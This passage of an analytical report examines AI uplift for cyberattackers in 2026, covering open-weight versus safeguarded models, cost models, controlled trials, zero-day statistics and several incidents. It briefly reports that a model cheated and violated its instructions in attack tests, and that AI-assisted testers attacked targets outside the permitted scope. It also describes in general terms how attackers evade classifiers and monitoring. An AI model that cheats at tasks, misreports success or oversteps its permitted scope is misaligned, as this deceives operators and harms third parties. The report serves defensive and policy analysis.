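The gap also overstates what a blocked attacker loses, because it compares the models' abilities without accounting for the safeguards that limit an attacker's use of a closed model. When Anthropic's classifiers block a request to Claude Fable 5.1, the much older Claude Opus 4.8 usually answers instead. The open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro is probably better at hacking than Opus 4.8, and it refused none of AISI's tasks. It may therefore already be the better choice for work that the classifiers reliably block.

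Open-weight models can have safeguards, but the developer can't enforce them on other people's computers. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so an independent repeat of the comparison would be useful. The exact percentage matters less than it would for a closed model, because somebody with a private copy can keep trying without being banned.

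These models also have faults that would cause problems for a criminal. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in tests by Irregular, GLM-5.3 carried out some multi-stage attacks but also violated its instructions. An agent that cheats to complete a task might falsely report to its operator that it has broken in.

### The cost of running a model privately

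GLM-5.3 can do valuable work for fairly little money. In an experiment reported in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had it study fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its maker, had published but not yet delivered to users. With about $1,000 of computing time, not counting the purchase of a machine, the model could build an attack that read a visitor's files and stole saved passwords as soon as a web page loaded. The researchers did this with six recent versions of Firefox.

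The largest open-weight models need several specialised processors, far more than an office computer has. Suppose a suitable server rents for $20 an hour or costs $250,000 to buy. Renting it for a three-week campaign would cost about $10,000. If the campaign produced 100 break-ins, that would be $100 each, twice the estimated token cost in the autumn 2026 campaign. Buying the server would cost $2,500 per break-in after one such campaign and $50 after fifty, plus electricity and repairs. Buying therefore makes more sense for a state group or a very busy gang than for a beginner.

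Attackers who don't insist on privacy can pay a hosting company by the token, as EvilTokens does. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, write that open models can do many of the same programming tasks as closed ones "at a fraction of the cost". Most of the extra expense of a private model comes from preventing other people from seeing its records. Among the forum users Check Point Research observed, some recommended private models to avoid monitoring, while others preferred commercial ones and thought their restrictions were easy to remove.

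Attackers already use open-weight models, both inside malware such as LAMEHUG and alongside commercial models in exploit_agent. BOSSAI, in which open-weight models did the attacking, comes closest to a full substitute for commercial models. Its agents made many mistakes, but it ran before or around the time Kimi K3.1 Pro's files were released, so those mistakes are weak evidence of how well the next such system will perform.

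### What disappears from the evidence

When attackers move to models they run privately, providers can no longer monitor them, so a fall in detected misuse is hard to interpret. Suppose a provider finds 200 attackers one month, tightens its safeguards, and finds only 80 the next. Its records would look the same whether the other 120 had all given up or had all switched to running open-weight models themselves.

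Records from other companies could show attackers switching to another commercial model, but attackers who use a private model leave no such record. Check Point Research warns that attacks through stolen keys or private models "remain unclassified".

An attacker's other options still leave evidence, but they distort it. One person with forty pooled accounts can look like forty attackers, so Anthropic's 832 banned accounts may represent fewer than 832 people or groups. If an attacker uses a stolen key, the activity is recorded under the name of the innocent company that owns the key.

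Published cases give a misleading picture of which models attackers prefer. Claude appears in many of them, partly because Anthropic looks for misuse and publishes what it finds. Nobody can monitor a model on a criminal's own server this way, so a lack of published cases involving an open-weight model is weak evidence that attackers avoid it.

### How much safeguards add to the price

An attacker who loses some of the work they pay for to refusals and bans has to buy more. If they lose a share q, only 1 − q of what they pay for is useful, so the model cost rises to 1/(1 − q) times what it was. In the autumn 2026 campaign, tokens cost about $50 per break-in. Losing half the work would raise that to $100, and losing nine tenths to $500.

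The table applies this to 1,200 websites, with the same assumed $10,000 of fixed costs as before. It also includes a weaker, unrestricted model that succeeds half as often. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Model | Break-ins | Tokens per break-in | Fixed costs per break-in | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, nothing lost | 100 | $50 | $100 | $150 |
| Strong, half the work lost | 100 | $100 | $100 | $200 |
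| Strong, nine tenths lost | 100 | $500 | $100 | $600 |
| Weaker, same price per site | 50 | $100 | $200 | $300 |
| Weaker, a tenth of the price per site | 50 | $10 | $200 | $210 |

Losing half the strong model's work to safeguards doubles the token cost per victim, and so does switching to a weaker model with half the success rate. But the weaker model also leaves the attacker with half as many victims over which to spread the fixed costs, so the total cost per victim is $300 instead of $200. An attacker would therefore tolerate quite strict safeguards before switching. If both models cost the same per site, the weaker one becomes the better deal only when the strong one loses more than 75% of its work. If the weaker model costs a tenth as much, that threshold falls to about 55%.

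The alternative also limits how much safeguards can raise an attacker's costs. If a weaker model can do the job for $210 per break-in, even perfect safeguards on the stronger model can't raise the cost above $210. For a criminal with a small margin, the price of using an open-weight model could still determine whether a campaign is worth running. If the average break-in brings in $250, the attacker makes a profit at $210 but a loss at $300.

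The formula assumes that an attacker can overcome any loss by spending more money. In practice, a refusal may waste almost nothing, because the model stops before doing much work, while a ban halfway through an attack may waste everything done up to that point. And if the model never helps with an essential step, paying for more attempts won't help, so the attacker has to do that step themselves or give it to another model.

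### When safeguards make a real difference

Safeguards restrict an attacker most when only the strongest models can do the job and their providers reliably block it. As of December 2026, breaking into a network as secure as Zero Energy seems to be such a job, since GPT-6.2 Astra can do it but Kimi K3.1 Pro has not managed to. The AI Security Institute tested the OpenAI models with their safeguards off, so a criminal would first have to defeat those safeguards, steal less restricted access or find a human expert.

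By contrast, criminals already have freely available models that are good enough for robbing poorly protected online shops. EvilTokens uses small, old models, which its makers could also easily replace.

State groups can afford the hardware to run their own models, so safeguards mainly limit their access to the most capable ones, and only temporarily. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, and Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. GLM-5.3, which Anthropic considers similarly strong at building exploits, came out in August. The restriction gave defenders a head start of about four months, which is long enough for a company like Tarn to install its updates if someone has written them.

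## Judging whether AI changed the outcome

Blocking an attacker's access to AI removes at most their uplift, the gap between what they achieve with AI and what they would achieve without it. This is not quite the same as the difference AI made to a particular victim. Suppose a gang used to break into three companies a month and now breaks into twelve with an AI agent. Its uplift is nine companies a month, but it would presumably have broken into three of the twelve anyway. If all we know about a company called Tarn is that it was one of the twelve, there is a 75% chance that AI made the difference. If Tarn had left a well-known flaw unpatched for months, the chance is lower, because easy targets are the ones the gang could have broken into without AI.

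### Four forms of uplift

| Form | What AI changes | Good evidence | What people may mistake for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | The attacker finishes the same attack sooner | Times for the same group, or similar ones, before and after | An ordinary script, or an easier target |
| Scale | The attacker hits more victims in the same time | Victims per month for the same group | A bigger gang, or a longer list of failed attempts |
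| Skill | The attacker does something that was beyond them | A trial in which similar people fail without AI | A tool that the attacker bought or copied |
| New kinds of attack | Somebody does what nobody could do before | No earlier example, and a reason why people couldn't do it | An old method with a new name |

Most published claims about speed lack the "before" figure, including the estimate that Cursor made the Aurora gang 30 to 50% faster.

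An uplift in speed can become an uplift in scale. A gang that needs a day for each company instead of a week can attack seven times as many. But it may still fail against every bank it attacks, because attacking more companies doesn't make it more skilled.

### Experiments with and without AI

Researchers can measure AI's effect by giving it to some people and withholding it from others, a comparison that real attacks don't provide. The AI Security Institute commissioned such a trial from RAND, an American research organisation. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which set 157 participants three chains of hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use leading chatbots of 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

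The chatbots made little measurable difference. On the easiest chain, the share of participants who finished was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. In general, the differences the study found could have been due to luck. In an invented example where 15 of 40 novices finished with AI and 8 of 40 finished without it, luck alone would produce a gap that large roughly one time in ten. Almost nobody finished the harder chains with or without AI, so those chains provided little evidence about whether AI helped.

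Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, though chance could explain these differences too. The novices gained most on the opening questions, so AI seems to have helped them more with getting started than with continuing. The chatbots refused some requests from half of the participants who had access to them, and 40% of those participants had to ask at least three more times.

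The findings were out of date within a month of publication. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), members of the same team gave the challenges to Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The human participants had had eight hours, but the agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers gave it simple instructions that required no real knowledge of hacking, and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

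The second study had no control group, but this matters little for the harder challenges because almost nobody had finished them before. However, the researchers saw one model save time and money by using progress another had left on a target. The targets also had no defenders, and Sperisen and colleagues point out that AI may help defenders too.

In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when people with testing experience work alongside an agent. They recruited 40 participants, paired them mainly by experience, and randomly chose one from each pair to use Claude Code with a DeepSeek model. The others could not use any language model. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical test network, where only the outermost part was reachable at the start. Experts scored each weakness a participant demonstrated, from one point for harmless information to eight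 for complete control of a system.

| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 65.95 | 26.75 |
| Median score | 56.5 | 13 |
| Highest score | 135 | 158 |
| Reached the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Attacked something outside the permitted targets | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

If the two groups were otherwise alike, about ten of the 13 people who reached the internal network with AI would not have done so without it. Those who got inside found weaknesses on about eight systems each, whether or not they had AI. The agent therefore seems to have helped people get in more than it helped them once they were inside.

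The best participant had no AI, and the group without it found 11 serious weaknesses that nobody in the AI group found. An expert may gain little from a model of this quality. The agent also ran once by itself and scored 76, more than the average participant with AI, but it never reached the internal network. One run is weak evidence, because an agent that got in 30% of the time would still probably fail a single test.

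Yu and colleagues chose their model partly because it rarely refuses security work, whereas RAND's participants had to argue with their chatbots. The two studies also used different tasks and kinds of people. Agents probably do give much more uplift than chatbots, but the studies don't separate that effect from these other differences.

A much larger comparison comes from a 72-hour contest on the training site Hack The Box. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, 73% of the 120 teams with AI finished at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the 958 without it. Teams chose whether to use AI, so the gap may partly reflect greater motivation among those that had set up an agent in advance. The advantage was largest among the lower-ranked teams, which fits AI's weaker showing at the top of the Chinese study.

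These experiments provide evidence about skill and, less clearly, speed. None of them tested scale, because nobody had to attack a thousand companies.

### From "productivity gains" to a "threshold"

Google's 2026 reports track how much AI helps real attackers. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group described "productivity gains" in research, phishing and malware development in the last quarter of 2025, but it had not seen state hackers achieve "breakthrough capabilities that fundamentally alter the threat landscape". One Chinese group, UNC795, used Gemini several days a week to fix code and do research. Ordinary programmers use AI in the same way, which suggests that Gemini helped the group work faster.

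The zero-day exploit that Google reported in May could be a case of AI increasing criminals' skill, but it perhaps had no victims. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that, besides Google's intervention, the criminals' own mistakes had probably interfered with its use.

Google said in September that it had still not seen attackers use a fully autonomous series of attack steps against real targets (Riley, 2026, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*). In November it announced that attackers had crossed a "significant threshold", based mainly on exploit_agent. Its analyst Kelli Vanderlee told Information Age that the new speed and scale "fundamentally alters traditional intrusion dynamics". In February, Google had said that something close to this was not happening.

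This change was partly in the attackers, who by autumn had better models and free harnesses. At least one had a system that could attack unattended. But Google was also judging different people by a different standard. Its February statement was about whether AI had given state-backed groups a breakthrough, while its November threshold was about whether a human was involved. The main example in November was a Russian speaker whom Google did not link to any state. AI may still not have given any state group a breakthrough.

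An AI system can hack autonomously without helping its operator achieve more than existing tools would. Without knowing how many organisations exploit_agent breached, nobody outside Google can compare its results with those of an ordinary scanner. The system's clearest advantage is that its operator doesn't need to wait for a skilled person to study each update.

The August attacks on PaperCut, the print management software, give a better idea of the speed. Riley reports that security researchers used language models to build working exploits within a day of the flaws' disclosure. Three days later, attackers who had probably done the same began a campaign against hundreds of organisations. In one case, they gained domain administrator rights, which give control of a company's whole Windows network, within minutes of first getting in.

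Criminals were already fast, even if the speed of the PaperCut attack sounds superhuman. According to TechInformed, the security company CrowdStrike found that criminals in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move beyond the first machine, and 27 seconds in the quickest case. Gaining control of a whole network is harder than reaching a second machine, so the PaperCut attack may well have been unusually quick, but the word "minutes" doesn't prove that it was.

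### Twenty-two zero-days in August

If AI is making attackers more capable, the effect might show up in overall counts as well as in individual cases. In November, Otto reported that Google had counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, up from 11 per month earlier in the year and a monthly average of eight in 2025.

The middle figure is probably misleading. In *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, Markovic (2026) describes a Google study of data up to August and gives a monthly average of 11 for 2026. If that average includes August, the eight-month total was about 88, with about 66 in the other seven months. The table also includes Google's totals for earlier years, taken from SiliconANGLE's *Google Threat Intelligence Group warns enterprise systems increasingly targeted by zero-day exploits* (2026).

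| Period | Exploited zero-days | Monthly average |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 | 8.3 |
| 2024 | 78 | 6.5 |
| 2025 | 90 | 7.5 |
| January to July 2026 | About 66 | About 9.4 |
| August 2026 | 22 | 22 |

Up to July, the year 2026 was only slightly busier than 2023, when AI could do little of this work. The trend looks striking almost entirely because of one month.

August's count of 22 zero-days could partly be luck. Zero-days don't arrive independently, because attackers often need several flaws for one attack. The two PaperCut flaws that attackers chained together in late August, for example, would count as two. If zero-days did arrive independently, at an average of 9.4 a month, about one month in 3,000 would have 22 or more. If they always came in pairs, about one month in 110 would, and the chance of at least one such month in eight would be about 7%.

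Better detection is another possible explanation. Google Threat Intelligence Group warns that its zero-day numbers can change as people discover past incidents. Markovic reports that the number of newly disclosed flaws of all kinds more than doubled, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Defenders learn from each disclosure what to look for in their old records. An attack that would have stayed secret in 2023 might enter the 2026 count because a researcher's AI found the same flaw.

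Attackers may also be hurrying. A spy agency that has kept a zero-day in reserve for years has reason to use it now, before somebody's AI finds it and the software's maker fixes it. AI would then have caused some of the increase without helping the attackers.

Finally, some attackers are probably finding more zero-days because they use AI, given the exploit that Google found in May. But the count doesn't show who used AI, and one month of data isn't enough to separate these causes. If the count stays near 22 for several more months, luck will be an unlikely explanation. Google could help distinguish AI use from better detection by publishing when attackers first used each flaw and whether their exploits showed signs of AI involvement.

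The case that AI changed the outcome is stronger for n-days, which are flaws that already have a fix. Google counted 141 exploited flaws between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025, an increase from about 10.6 a month to 17.6. Zero-days account for about three of the extra seven a month, and n-days for the other four. Google's researchers say it is possible that attackers find it easier to have AI study updates than to search for unknown flaws, and exploit_agent did study updates. But disclosures also doubled, which gave attackers twice as many n-days to choose from.

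Exploitation is still rare. Google saw attackers use 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026, so the doubling of disclosures does not mean that attacks doubled.

### The PHP flaws

In October researchers used AI models to find two flaws in PHP, a language that an estimated 70% of websites use. The flaws had been there for about a decade. On 21 October PHP's makers released a fix, and the US agency CISA said it had seen no attacks. Five days later CISA added the flaws to its list of flaws that attackers were exploiting, and gave civilian federal agencies until 29 October to fix them, as Lake reports.

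AI's contribution is clearest at the start, in finding the PHP flaws. PHP's code is public and many programmers had ten years to notice the flaws, so finding them looks like a real gain in skill. But the people who gained it were researchers trying to get the flaws fixed.

AI's effect on the attackers' side is much less clear. If AI wrote most of the hundreds of broken exploits that followed, as Otto reported was likely, they show how many people tried, not how many succeeded. Anyone with a chatbot can now produce something that looks like an exploit. If 300 people each published one and 290 were useless, the other ten could still do great damage, because any number of attackers can copy a single working exploit. But an experienced person might have written that exploit without AI.

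We know that AI found the flaws and that attackers exploited them, but we don't know whether AI helped the attackers who succeeded. Without AI, the flaws might have stayed hidden for another decade, or a spy agency might have found them and told nobody.

Defenders have to check whether each new exploit works and whether their systems would stop it, so hundreds of junk exploits take time away from installing the fix.

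### The Binance theft

In late October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft...* (2026). Futurism reported in November that Binance had investigated the theft and described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

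The AI tool belonged to Binance. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that the only new element of the hack was that the victim had AI, and that the other steps needed none.

This makes the theft hard to classify, because the useful comparison is between Binance with and without its AI tool, rather than between the attacker with and without AI. If the tool could reach systems that no single employee could, the thieves might have failed without it. If it had the same access as an ordinary employee, a group that had already spent months on the job might have stolen that employee's password instead. It isn't clear from the published accounts how much access the tool had.

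Segal's argument is also consistent with the attackers having used AI they didn't need. In February Google Threat Intelligence Group described another North Korean group, UNC2970, which impersonates corporate recruiters and had used Gemini to research technical jobs and salaries. The Binance thieves could have prepared their interviews the same way. AI would at most have made them faster, since North Korean hackers were posing as recruiters long before they had chatbots.

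An AI tool therefore played a part in the theft, but it would be misleading to say that AI stole $6.3 billion. The distinction matters for prevention, because stricter refusals in Claude or Gemini might have done nothing for Binance, while tighter limits on what its own tool could do might have helped a great deal. The theft is also so large that any total of losses from AI hacking that includes it will mostly reflect this one disputed case.

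### Known methods at a new speed

Many specialists think AI mostly speeds up what attackers already do. The evidence for this is strong, and even exploit_agent automated a job that people used to do by hand. On this view, Tarn should install updates, protect passwords and watch its network, as it should have done all along.

Others accept all this but argue that enough speed and scale changes who can attack whom. One person used familiar techniques to attack nine Mexican government agencies, which might once have required a team. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, told Information Age that states keep an advantage in long, sophisticated operations. Smaller criminal groups gain because AI lowers the cost of work they once needed a specialist to do.

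Modest gains can also multiply. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) breaks AI's effect down into the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much harm results. In its simplest form,

total harm = attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × harm per success.

If AI raised each of the four factors by half, no single change would look revolutionary, but total harm would be about five times as high because the factors multiply.

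Saving time can have a similar effect. Suppose a gang needs 30 days to build an exploit from an update. A company that installs the update on day 43, Verizon's median for flaws known to be exploited, is exposed to that gang for 13 days. If AI cuts the gang's time to four days, the company is exposed for 39 days, three times as long, even though the gang has learned no new technique.

The two views therefore disagree more about what counts as a changed outcome than about the facts. The first view is enough for choosing Tarn's defences, because the same measures still work. But Tarn's chance of being attacked depends on how many people can try and how quickly they can act, so estimating it requires the second view.

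Neither view settles whether attackers will keep the advantage. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) argues that they might, because the most powerful AI is expensive to run and a defender has to pay for it across every system it owns, while an attacker can concentrate on a few. Junfeng Yang, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Lake that AI has made old flaws cheaper to find and exploit but has not sped up defence. He thinks this may be temporary, because AI could eventually install updates by itself without interrupting a company's work. If an agent did that for Tarn on the day each update came out, a gang that needed four days to write an exploit would find the flaw already fixed.
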